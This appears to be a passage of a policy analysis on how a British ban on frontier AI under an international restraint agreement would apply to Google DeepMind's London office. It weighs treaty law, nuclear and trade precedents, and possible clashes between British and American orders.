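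Another proposal would have middle powers form a coalition without waiting for Washington or Beijing. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Britain and the European Union together have about a fifth of the world's GDP but only about 6% of its people, so a British signature would have little effect until India or several other populous countries joined. Members would follow a set of rules like MIRI's. The proposal adds pressure on non-members, starting with export controls on AI hardware and software and restrictions on imported AI services, and rising to complete economic isolation.

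These penalties are meant for countries that stay out, and the outline of the proposal makes no provision for a laboratory that operates in a member state but has an owner in a non-member state. If Britain joined and the United States did not, ministers would have to end frontier research at King's Cross, stop the London office from sending controlled software to its parent company, and restrict Gemini as an import. These measures would combine the ban on acts in Britain with the ban on sales. The United States might then put pressure on Britain alone to make it leave. The proposal acknowledges this danger and suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect, so Britain would face threats whether it stayed or left.

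So neither proposal has a rule for foreign-owned laboratories. A British negotiator would need to add one, at least to settle whether a member state is responsible for what a parent company does abroad with its subsidiary's research.

### Whether Google would move the work

The main objection to a British ban is that Google would move London's share of the work on Gemini to California and invite the staff to follow. MIRI argues more generally that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who moved to a country outside the agreement would help that country disproportionately.

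Google could move its London work to the United States more easily than most companies could. Its managers, chips and probably its model weights are already there, and American law provides a visa for employees a company transfers from a foreign office after a year's service. Google might not need to transfer many people. The notes to MIRI's draft put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and the group critical to frontier work probably in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, as saying there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount of compute to build a frontier model. If he is roughly right, Google might retain most of the London expertise it needs by making good offers to a few dozen people.

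One reply is that many of the staff would stay. The evidence is indirect and mixed. Kavukcuoglu and Borgeaud went to California to lead large projects, but less senior staff with British partners and children at school have less reason to go. Hassabis is staying, and in March 2025 he credited Britain's universities and talent for the country's place at the front of the field, as Sandle reported for Reuters. David Silver left Google and started his new company in London. None of these people faced a law that made their work in Britain a crime, so their choices are only a rough guide.

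Google could keep employing the people who stayed by moving them to research that the agreement allowed, such as drug discovery or weather forecasting. MIRI wants its coalition to fund safer research posts for former frontier developers, partly to make them more expensive for others to hire. One precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. But a British fund probably couldn't match Google's salaries for the best-paid researchers.

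A ban on British nationals is meant to cover researchers who leave Britain. The American chip rule of October 2022 offers some evidence that such bans work on individuals, since employers took American engineers off advanced Chinese projects within days. Some people eventually escape the ban by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, has since given up his American citizenship. This would be slow for a British researcher in California, because Britain lets its citizens renounce their nationality only if they have another or are about to get one, and becoming an American usually takes five years of permanent residence.

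But the American engineers of 2022 were helping a rival of their own government, whereas a British researcher who moved to Mountain View would be taking a legal job in an allied country. A British jury might not want to send that person to prison, and ministers might not want to try. A nationality ban would also not cover foreign researchers in London, who could leave for California without breaking British law.

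Moving a large team would still take time, and people who are arranging visas and selling houses do less research. Gemini would probably be delayed by less than a year, since most of its staff and all of its leaders would carry on as before. The delay would be greatest in the London teams' work that nobody in California could take over quickly.

With enough warning, Google could avoid much of even that loss. After Britain signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, Parliament took more than three years to write the ban into law. In half that time, Google could move the staff who were willing to relocate, have the others train their replacements, and leave behind an office that no longer did any frontier work. Ministers who wanted the ban to slow Gemini down would need a bill ready before they signed the treaty.

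The British government might not want Google DeepMind to move its frontier work to California. The move would defeat most of the pledge's purpose if Britain meant to reduce the amount of frontier AI in the world. If Britain meant to satisfy other states that it had given up such work, the move would help it keep its word, because the work would have left its territory, unless the pledge also covered British nationals abroad. Britain would then still be answerable for its citizens in Mountain View but would have no practical means of stopping them.

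## Whether an American exemption would cover work done in London

A British ban on frontier AI would apply to Google DeepMind's King's Cross office regardless of who owned it, so Google's lawyers would look for protection in the restraint agreement. If the agreement exempted the United States, they could argue that Google DeepMind is an American laboratory and that its London staff share the exemption. That argument would probably fail unless the agreement explicitly covered work in London, because exempting one state normally leaves other states' duties unchanged.

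Even a successful argument would settle only what Britain owed to other states. An exemption lets governments permit the work but does not require them to. Parliament could still ban the work, and the London staff would have to obey until Parliament made an exception for them.

### A state, a company or a site

Negotiators could attach the exemption to the American state, to named companies or to named sites. The invented wordings in this table show how much depends on that choice.

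| Exemption for | Possible wording | Is London inside? |
|---|---|---|
| A state | "These limits do not apply to the United States." | Probably not |
| Named companies | "No party need stop frontier work by Google LLC or the companies it owns." | Yes |
| Named sites | "These limits do not apply at the data centres listed in the annex." | Probably not, unless the annex lists King's Cross |

The simplest exemption to write is one for a state. In a treaty, "the United States" means the American state, and Google LLC is a private company. International law treats a private company's conduct as the state's own only in limited cases, such as when the government directs it. Google would have to show that the parties meant the exemption to cover American companies as well, including their work outside the United States.

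A company exemption would suit Google best, provided it covered the right companies. If it covered only Google LLC, a researcher employed by another Alphabet company might not be exempt. If it covered every company that Alphabet owned, Alphabet could extend the exemption by opening an office in another member state or buying a rival laboratory. Negotiators could prevent this by fixing the list of exempt companies and countries on the day of signature.

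A site exemption would be the easiest to inspect. India's 2006 nuclear plan is a precedent. It listed 14 of the country's 22 power reactors for international inspection and left the others out. An AI annex would probably list data centres, where inspectors can count chips, and the London office has very few chips. An engineer at King's Cross who adjusted a training run at a listed site in Iowa would be a borderline case, because an exemption for the run might cover everyone who worked on it, while an exemption for the site would cover only the work done in Iowa.

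### The argument that London is inside

Google would argue that Gemini is an American model to which some people in London contribute. Alphabet owns the laboratory, managers in California decide what happens to Gemini, and most of the training chips are probably in the United States, as are the weights of unreleased models.

Ownership is the weakest of the four as a legal argument, because it would exempt too much. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. If American ownership were enough, Microsoft could do frontier work there under the American exemption, a result neither government is likely to have intended.

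Google could make a better argument from the location of the chips and weights, and would barely need the exemption to make it. If Britain's pledge covered only training, the London office could carry on without breaking it. The argument would fail if the pledge also covered research, as MIRI's draft partly does.

### What the law of treaties adds

The argument against Google starts from the general rules on treaties, most of which are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Treaty Series, 1980). Britain and China are parties to it. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts many of its rules as customary law, so all three governments would probably argue from much the same text.

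Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires each party to perform its treaties in good faith, and Article 27 bars it from using its own law as an excuse for not doing so. Article 29 makes a treaty binding on each party for its "entire territory", unless a different intention appears. Google DeepMind's King's Cross offices are on British territory, and the article has no exception for foreign-owned offices. If Britain had promised not to permit frontier AI on its territory, it would have to stop the work there, even if the United States were released from its own promise.

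The weak point in this argument is the phrase about a different intention, since states can agree to treat part of a country differently. At Lakenheath in Suffolk, for example, American military authorities can try American airmen because NATO states signed an agreement on visiting forces in 1951 and Parliament gave effect to it in 1952. This shows that Britain could accept an American exception on its soil, but also that governments usually write such exceptions down, and a company has a weaker claim than an air force to an unwritten one.

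If the wording was unclear, Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would require the parties to read it in its ordinary meaning and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Much could depend on that purpose. If the parties wanted as few frontier developers as possible, Google could say that its London staff add no new developer. If they wanted frontier work to happen only where inspectors could watch it, a second office in another country would defeat the purpose. Article 32 would also let the parties consult the negotiating record. Google DeepMind's London office is well known, so if the record didn't mention it, that would count somewhat against Google.

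Google's position could improve with time. Under Article 31, interpreters also consider how the parties have applied a treaty, if their practice shows that they agree on its meaning. If Britain openly let the London office continue for several years and no other party objected, Google's lawyers could argue that every party had accepted the arrangement. A single prompt objection from China would probably defeat that argument.

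The United States might also stay out of the agreement. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. The United States would be free to continue at home, but it would gain no right to have its companies' work continue in Britain. Article 36 allows the parties to grant the United States that right, but only if they intend to.

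Britain and the United States also could not safely fix the problem with a side agreement. The Vienna Convention lets two parties change a treaty between themselves only if the treaty provides for it, or if the treaty doesn't prohibit the change and the change is compatible with the treaty's purpose and leaves the other parties' rights intact. They must also normally notify the other parties. The change would affect those parties' rights, including China's right to see frontier work stop in Britain. If Britain signed a side agreement anyway, it would still owe China its original duty, under Article 30 of the Convention.

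If the treaty allowed it, the United States could exempt itself through a reservation, a statement by which a state excludes part of a treaty for itself. Under Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Britain could then rely on the same reservation in its dealings with the United States, so the United States might have no right to complain if Britain did not apply that part. Britain would still owe the same duties to the other parties, so China or Japan could complain.

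### The nuclear treaty's two classes

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* puts states into two classes and doesn't mention companies. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

That test depends only on a state's history. Britain would still meet it after dismantling every warhead, while India never can because it first tested a device in 1974. An AI treaty that copied the test might exempt any state that had trained a frontier model before a certain date. The parties would then have to decide whether Gemini counted as British, American or both. A British government that wanted to keep the London office open might even claim the exemption, though that would be awkward just after promising to give up the technology.

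The two classes have different duties:

- **Nuclear-weapon states** may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". They may not help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- **Non-nuclear-weapon states** may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek or receive help in making them. They must also accept inspection of their peaceful nuclear activities.

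If an AI treaty gave Britain and America these duties, the American exemption would make the London office's position worse. The United States would have promised not to help Britain obtain frontier AI. Giving people at King's Cross access to Gemini's weights or Google's training clusters could break that promise, though the same access would be lawful in California. Google might answer that it was helping its own staff, not the British state. The nuclear treaty is vague on that point, and in 2004 the UN Security Council separately required all states to forbid private groups to make nuclear weapons.

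Work in the other direction is less restricted. Article II does not forbid a non-nuclear-weapon state from helping a nuclear-weapon state with its weapons. Under an AI treaty closely modelled on it, a London researcher could perhaps send ideas to California, as long as Britain wasn't itself "making" frontier AI and California sent nothing restricted back. But the London office would not last long if it never saw the results.

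Google's best nuclear precedent is probably the bombs that the United States keeps in several NATO countries with no nuclear weapons of their own, including Germany and Italy. The United States argues that it has transferred neither the weapons nor control over them, because American forces hold them in peacetime. Google could similarly argue that Gemini stays under American control while Londoners work on it. But the London staff help to build the model, which is closer to the manufacture that Article II forbids than hosting finished bombs is.

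Extending the exemption to London later would also be hard. An amendment to the nuclear treaty needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. If an AI treaty had a similar rule, a single powerful state could block the extension.

### American managers at a British bomb factory

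Britain has already let American companies run the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which is based at Aldermaston in Berkshire and designs, makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. The government handed its operation to private contractors in 1993. A consortium called AWE Management Limited took over in April 2000 and owned AWE plc, which employed the staff and ran the sites.

Lockheed Martin, the American arms company, began as one of three equal partners in the consortium that ran Britain's warhead factory. A minister told Parliament that the consortium was "not an American company", according to Hansard (2000), Parliament's official record. In December 2008 the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels agreed to sell its third to a British subsidiary of Jacobs, an American engineering group. By 2020 Lockheed Martin held 51%, and Jacobs and the British company Serco held 24.5% each, according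 to *No Go for GOCO*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. American groups therefore held about three-quarters of the business.

The warheads remained British throughout. Hansard's *Written Statements* (2009) record the reasons the government gave for this when it announced the Jacobs sale: it set the requirements, owned all the sites and assets, and held a special share that would let it take control of AWE plc if necessary. The company also worked under British law. It held British nuclear site licences, and in 2018 a court fined it £1 million for safety offences.

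This is good evidence against the claim that an American owner makes work American. It also shows a practical fault in any test based on share ownership. Under a treaty that defined an American company as one majority-owned by Americans, Aldermaston would have changed nationality when its partners traded shares, although the same people were making the same warheads for the same customer.

But the facts that made the warheads British would make Gemini American:

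| | Aldermaston under the consortium | Google DeepMind in London |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the operating company | A consortium, latterly with an American majority | Alphabet |
| Owner of the main equipment | The British government | Alphabet companies |
| Who decides what to build | The British government | Google's managers in California |
| Who receives the product | The British government | Google |
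| British power to take over | A special share | No equivalent |
| Law that applies on the site | British | British |

Google could cite the middle rows to argue that Gemini is an American project. Britain's critics could cite the last row to reply that the office is still in Britain, where the British government must keep its promises. The critics have the better argument under a pledge about territory, but Google's would be stronger under a treaty that assigned each model to one country and restricted only the models.

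AWE is also a limited guide because Britain and the United States are both nuclear-weapon states, so American involvement at Aldermaston never brought together states from the treaty's two classes. In the AI case, Britain would have given up frontier work and the United States would not. Warheads are also physical objects that a government can count and lock up, while an engineer in London can change a model in Iowa by sending only data across the Atlantic.

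The arrangement ended because the government thought it worked badly. Three large building projects had run late and over budget, and RUSI describes complaints about how AWE supervised its subcontractors. The Ministry of Defence took all the ordinary shares on 1 July 2021, according to *AWE plc* (2021), the UK government document setting out the new arrangements. The government could do this without stopping warhead production because it already owned the sites and was the only customer. If the government bought DeepMind Technologies Limited, however, it would not get Gemini or the chips.

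### What proposals for AI would give allies

Few published designs for international AI agreements put states into fixed classes. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, comes closest in his September 2024 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His "NPT for AI" would withhold advanced chips from states that fail to meet international safeguards, but it lets states move between the two classes.

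Under that scheme, Britain could import the chips if it met the safeguards. Otherwise, other members would stop sending them, even to Google's British data centres, despite their American ownership. A cutoff would hardly affect Gemini, because the London researchers could still use chips in America. Belfield designed the scheme to stop unsafe countries from building large clusters, and it would need an extra rule to stop their residents from using clusters in other countries.

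Belfield also proposes a frontier AI partnership between the American government, its allies and companies such as Alphabet. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which places allies in three tiers according to what they pay. Each tier has different rights to technology and a different place in the queue for aircraft. In the AI partnership, allies would share the cost and contribute their own strengths, which for Britain and Canada would be skilled researchers and close intelligence ties with Washington.

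Allies would share in the work but have less of the authority. Belfield expects the American government to take the main decisions, with allies "notified or consulted". The chips would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. The partnership might send the trained model's weights to licensed organisations in allied countries, and those organisations could adapt the model and offer it to local users under monitoring. Private developers could eventually join to get first access to the newest chips.

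Under the allied partnership, researchers at a London laboratory might join the central project, and the laboratory could apply to be one of the licensed organisations. But these rights would depend on Britain's membership, and Britain might not be able to join if it had pledged to forgo frontier AI. Even members might get less than they hoped for. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and that the United States shut them out after the war. He also rates the allied partnership as less feasible than either a private or a purely American project. In September 2026, the White House asked for American officials to test new models before AISI does, which is a further reason to doubt that Washington would treat allied access as a right.

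Some researchers in countries that would be in the lower class oppose such a hierarchy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of "bridge powers" could build frontier models together and need to do so to protect their sovereignty. Uppsala University (2026) published a similar proposal for mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere. Its researchers complain that Europe's best AI for cyber security comes from a private company under a foreign government's revocable licence. An exemption that covered Google's London office while France and Sweden had to stop would add to that grievance.

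### A clause that would cover London

None of these proposals would place an American company's British office inside an American exemption if Britain had given up the work. Negotiators who wanted that result would have to write it. In plain words, the clause might read:

1. Britain may allow frontier AI research and engineering at the Google DeepMind offices listed in the annex, although it has agreed to stop such work elsewhere.
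2. The work must be for a model that Google LLC directs and trains in the United States under the American exemption.
3. Nobody may carry out a frontier training run in Britain, or keep the weights of an unreleased frontier model there.
4. The permission covers everyone who works at the listed offices for Google LLC or for another company that Alphabet wholly owns, whatever their nationality.
5. The agreement's inspectors may visit the offices and see records of what the staff do on computers abroad.
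6. The United States answers to the other parties for the work. Britain answers for the inspectors' access.
7. The permission ends if Alphabet sells the laboratory, if the American exemption ends, or one year after Britain or the United States gives notice.

The opening paragraph is essential because it changes Britain's duty, which a sentence addressed only to the United States would not do. The limits on chips and weights keep London from becoming a second training centre, and the wording on employers avoids the problem of who is on whose payroll.

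All the parties would have to accept the clause. Parliament would then have to add a matching exception to whichever form of ban it chose, or the staff would still be breaking British law. The clause would not give the staff a right to American technology, so the Commerce Department could still block their access with an export order.

### What each government would object to

British ministers would have trouble explaining the clause at home. They would have promised to give up frontier AI and then excused the country's best-known AI laboratory. A British-owned start-up might have to stop work while Google continued in London. Britain would also have to admit inspectors to a project it didn't control, and the United States could end the arrangement by giving notice. In return, Britain would keep some highly paid jobs and perhaps some influence with the people who build Gemini. A government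 that cared most about the jobs might accept these terms, but one that had made the pledge because it thought frontier AI was dangerous probably wouldn't.

The American government might see no need for the clause. With an exemption at home, it could let Google move the important work to California, where the staff and the machines are both under American law. The clause would make the government responsible for mostly foreign employees abroad and would open Google's computer records to international inspectors. Security officials would also worry about spies. Belfield recalls that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Alphabet would have to persuade Washington that losing the London researchers would do more harm than accepting these burdens and risks.

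China would first object to the American exemption itself. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint is the rational choice for both countries if it is mutual. An exemption for the United States would make it one-sided. China's view matters because China is an obvious party to any serious agreement. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), AI risk was at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting between the two leaders.

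If China did accept an exemption for the United States, it would probably still resist extending it to London. It has raised a similar objection to AUKUS, the pact under which Britain and the United States are helping Australia to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines will not carry nuclear weapons, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that moving reactors and weapons-grade uranium to Australia, a non-nuclear-weapon state, violates the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments reject that reading. At the treaty's review conference in May, Ambassador Shen Jian of China accused a small number of countries of applying double standards (Shen, 2026, *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People’s Republic of China*).

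Chinese diplomats could make the same charge about work at King's Cross, where an exempt state would be sharing restricted technology with an ally that had promised to do without it. They would also ask which other offices the exemption might cover, since Google and its American competitors have staff in many allied countries. China might demand the same right for Chinese companies' laboratories abroad, which Washington would be unlikely to grant. China would more readily accept a short permission, just long enough for the London staff to finish or hand over their work, than a permanent one.

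## What happens if London and Washington give opposite orders

If the restraint agreement had no clause for the London office, Britain and the United States could give Google opposite orders about the same staff. Google would probably obey each government in its own territory. Where it could not satisfy both, it would probably obey Washington, which can do Alphabet more harm. Three earlier disputes support this guess. In two, American officials tried to control companies in Europe, and in the third, Britain tried to control an American company's service.

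### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline about 3,000 miles long to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress (Hardt and Gold, 1982), reports that European firms had contracts for the compressor stations that push the gas along, and that all of these firms depended on an American company, General Electric (GE), for a patented rotor. British firms had won more than £200 million of the work. An MP said that one of them, John Brown Engineering of Clydebank, had a share worth over £100 million (Hansard, 1982).

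After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. GE could no longer export its rotors, but a French firm, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make them under licence. In June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American licences.

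John Brown was a British company with British owners, so the American claim over it came from a contract. Since the early 1950s, American firms that licensed technology abroad had required the buyer to follow American rules on resale, as the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) explains.

Britain responded with the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament had passed after a series of quarrels over American competition law. To use it against a foreign trade rule, a minister first makes an order naming the rule, on the grounds that it applies to business done outside the foreign country and damages British trading interests. The minister can then direct anyone who does business in Britain not to comply with the rule. Disobeying a direction is a crime, punishable by an unlimited fine but not prison.

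The British government made its order on 30 June. Peter Rees, the trade minister, called it a legal preliminary and told MPs that it did not release British firms from any contract (Hansard, 1982). He also protested to the American Commerce Secretary in Washington, without result. On 2 August Lord Cockfield, the Trade Secretary, directed four companies, including John Brown, to ignore the embargo, which he called "repugnant in international law". He said he had kept the list short to avoid escalating the dispute. An opposition peer thought the directions would save about 3,000 jobs (Hansard, 1982). By November ministers had sent directions to three more firms (Hansard, 1987).

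The direction probably suited John Brown, which wanted to deliver its turbines and could now tell American officials that British law left it no choice. On 9 September a Soviet freighter left Glasgow carrying six of the turbines. The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982) reported that GE had supplied their rotors and blades.

France had gone further and ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texan company, to ship its compressors, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), a memo that supported Reagan's policy. Dresser's own government forbade the shipment while its subsidiary's government demanded it, a conflict Google might one day face. The subsidiary shipped the compressors. Dresser sued the Commerce Department in Washington to prevent sanctions against it, as an order by Judge Joyce Hens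 Green records, but the suit did not prevent them.

The department at first cut the offending French firms off from all American exports. Within days the Treasury Secretary, Donald Regan, admitted that this was too sweeping and limited the penalty to oil and gas equipment and technology, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. John Brown received the narrower penalty, which was still serious for a company that built turbines to GE's design. The British direction had freed John Brown to ship the turbines it had, but no British minister could make GE send more rotors, and a GE spokesman had said that GE would obey its own government.

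Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November and announced in an address that the allies had substantially agreed on a common policy for trade with the Soviet bloc (Reagan Library, 1982). The allies promised not to sign new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, according to the White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), but kept their existing contracts. NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline accord* reported that President Mitterrand denied France was part of any such accord.

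The Margaret Thatcher Foundation holds minutes of a White House meeting four days earlier that suggest how the two sides reached this outcome. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, told colleagues that the allies had been careful not to discuss the sanctions in their talks with him, so they did not feel they were negotiating under duress. Reagan could present the new policy as a gain, and the Europeans could keep their contracts. Soviet gas began to flow through the pipeline in 1984, roughly on schedule.

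### An administrator at Fruehauf

In 1965, a French court had found another way round an American order. American shareholders linked to the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of Fruehauf-France, which made truck trailers. According to Quimbee's summary of *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from the company to export to China. American law at the time banned almost all trade with China, and the US Treasury told the Detroit company to have the contract cancelled.

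Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract, and the subsidiary's French directors went to court. The court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and complete the order. An appeal court in Paris upheld the appointment because cancelling the order might have ruined the company and put more than 600 people out of work. Berliet got its trailers, and the Treasury did not punish the Detroit company, accepting that it had lost control of its subsidiary.

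So the court had protected the American parent as well as the French workers. But it could do so only because French directors had asked it to and the French factory could build the trailers without help from the parent company in Detroit.

### Britain's order to Apple

The Apple dispute concerns a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to keep the ability to help with investigations. Apple offers iCloud users Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the encryption keys for most of their stored data on their own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even under a court order. In early 2025 the press reported that the Home Office had served Apple with a notice requiring it to preserve access.

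Apple withdrew the option from Britain in February 2025 rather than build a way in, and this appears to have amounted to compliance, according to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. American politicians objected because the notice reportedly also covered users outside Britain. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to what one hears about China.

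Britain reportedly withdrew that notice later in 2025 and then issued another aimed only at British users. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, describes the change as a defeat under American pressure followed by a second attempt. Apple has challenged the new notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance cases. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers and that the notice interferes too much with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights.

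On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which ministers had refused to admit for almost two years. It has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. Users in other countries keep the option, but new British users still cannot turn it on, and existing British users will eventually have to turn it off. Apple had set no deadline for them by the day of the ruling.

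Apple did not face contradictory orders as Dresser did, because Washington never ordered it to disobey Britain. American officials instead pressured the British government into dropping the part of its demand that affected people outside Britain. Britain has kept the part that affects people in Britain, at least until the hearing.

### What decided the outcomes

| | Fruehauf, 1965 | Pipeline, 1982 | Apple, since 2025 |
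|---|---|---|---|
| Who held what the work needed | The French factory | European firms held finished turbines; GE held most of the rotors | Apple, which controls its software everywhere |
| Who could punish the parent or supplier | The United States, which chose not to | The United States, and GE obeyed it | Britain could act against Apple's British business; the United States could act against Britain |
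| What else was under negotiation | Nothing that clearly affected the result | Steel imports, and credit for the Soviet Union | Tariffs and a technology deal |
| Result | The factory delivered | Firms delivered what they could, and Washington lifted its sanctions after five months | Britain narrowed its demand to its own territory |

In the two older cases, the outcome depended mainly on who had the goods. A government could defeat the American order as long as somebody on its soil had the goods and wanted to ship them. It could no longer do so once the next part had to come from America.

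None of the three American parents or suppliers openly defied its own government. Fruehauf of Detroit came closest to escaping Washington's control, but only after a court took its subsidiary out of its hands. Dresser let its French subsidiary ship under French orders and asked an American court for relief.

Wider negotiations affected how long each government held out. In 1982 the United States was also threatening penalties on European steel, and Baroness Seear warned in the Lords that a trade war was close. But Britain had France, Italy and West Germany on its side, and Reagan needed all four for his policy towards Moscow. When Washington opposed a Soviet oil pipeline twenty years earlier, West Germany gave way and stopped three of its steel companies from supplying pipe, while Britain treated the NATO resolution against such sales as non-binding and kept selling. In a dispute over Google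 DeepMind, Britain would probably be alone, because no other ally has a comparable share of the laboratory.

### What Britain has to bargain with

Current negotiations between the two countries are going badly for Britain. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. American companies, including Google, announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Within three months the deal had stalled over British food rules, online safety law and the digital services tax. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks restarted in February 2026 but remained stuck on online safety and the tax, and that some of the promised investment has since fallen through.

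The digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies to groups that earn more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million of it from British users, so Google pays it. The tax raised about £800 million in 2024–25.

In April 2026, Trump threatened Britain with "a big tariff" over its digital services tax (Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). In June he extended the threat to a 100% tariff on any country with such a tax (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). By August Britain was signalling that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood cites a report that ministers would replace it only once a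 global arrangement existed, which could take a long time.

A British ban on frontier AI would become part of the existing dispute over how foreign governments treat American companies. A White House memorandum of February 2025 threatens tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations that discriminate against them. Even a ban that applied the same rules to every company could fall mainly on Google, because Google DeepMind does most of the frontier work in Britain.

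Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale*, an essay on the 2025 deal, argues that British ministers negotiated as if they were weak, although they had skilled researchers, good data and a productive research system to offer. The researchers are an asset in a dispute about a laboratory, but they can move, and Washington would be better placed than London to benefit if they did. The essay also predates the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026.

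Ministers do not seem to think their position is strong. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials that he would not target American technology firms (PoliticsHome, *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy*, 2026). But the tax has survived six years of American threats, and the second Apple notice is still in force. The two governments can also keep their disputes separate when it suits them. In September they agreed a defence AI deal while the technology talks were stuck (Koopman, *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*, 2026).

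Repealing the digital services tax is probably the best concession Britain could offer in a dispute over Google DeepMind. Repeal would cost the Treasury less than a tariff would cost exporters, and American officials clearly want it. But Britain can make that concession only once, and may use it to avoid tariffs before any such dispute begins.

### If Britain bans the work and Washington wants it to continue

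Suppose Parliament banned frontier work in Britain in a single day, with the speed it showed over British Steel, and Washington objected.

In the first week, Google would almost certainly obey the British order in London. Its staff there would face prison if they continued the work, and Google could cut off their access to Gemini's training systems within hours. Inspectors could visit the King's Cross office. The American government has no obvious power to make an engineer in London break British law. It could give Google a priority defence order for a model, but Google would fill it from California.

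Britain would forbid the work in London, while the United States would permit it at home and complain about the ban, so Google would not really be under opposite orders. Washington could still hurt Britain. It could threaten a tariff the same day, ask American laboratories to stop giving AISI their new models, as it did in September, and walk out of the technology talks.

The harder conflict would come if American officials ordered Google to recover everything the London teams knew. British ministers could use another part of the 1980 Act to forbid people in Britain from giving commercial documents or information to foreign authorities. They did this in March 1981, when an American regulator demanded information from a British company. The power would protect files that existed only in London, but there are probably few of these.

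Over the first year, Google would move the people who were willing to go, and Washington would press for repeal. The Apple case suggests that a rule about work in Britain would last, because it resembles the second notice and would do the United States very little harm once the important staff had moved. A rule that made it a crime for Google LLC to train a model in Iowa would resemble the first notice, and ministers would probably have to drop it. A ban on selling new Gemini models in Britain would fall between the two. It would apply only to the British market, but so does the digital services tax, which has drawn a threat of 100% tariffs.

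Tax disputes are a weak guide to how much punishment Britain would accept. A government that had banned frontier AI because it feared a catastrophe might put up with a tariff for years. But it would have to explain to exporters why they should pay for a ban that had moved Gemini's London teams to California without stopping work on the model.

### If Washington cuts off London and Britain wants the work to continue

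Suppose the Commerce Department sent Google LLC a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June, but naming the unreleased Gemini models, and Britain wanted the London teams to keep working on those models.

The employees would lose access to the technology the same evening, but not their jobs. Export law controls technology rather than employment, and a British employer planning 100 or more redundancies must consult for 45 days before the first takes effect. Downing Street would ask for an exemption, as it did in June.

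Ministers could also use the 1980 Act to forbid DeepMind Technologies Limited, and any other Alphabet company that does business in Britain, from complying with the American letter. They would need to make an order and then issue directions. In 1982 they waited 33 days between the two, but the Act does not require a delay, and they could do both within a week.

This move would be much weaker than it was on the Clyde, where John Brown had six turbines at the dockside and had only to load them. The London researchers use weights and chips that are probably in the United States, and Google LLC can shut them out by changing a setting in California. The Act targets foreign rules as they apply outside the country that made them, but Google LLC would be obeying an American rule in America. The English company would comply with the letter by doing nothing.

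A direction might help preserve access to any copies of the weights in Britain. Ministers could forbid Google's British companies to delete them or deny London staff access to them. But the only known British copies are of a smaller, released model, and Google LLC may be able to disable them from abroad. Any manager who obeyed British law by keeping access open would risk prosecution if they later travelled to California.

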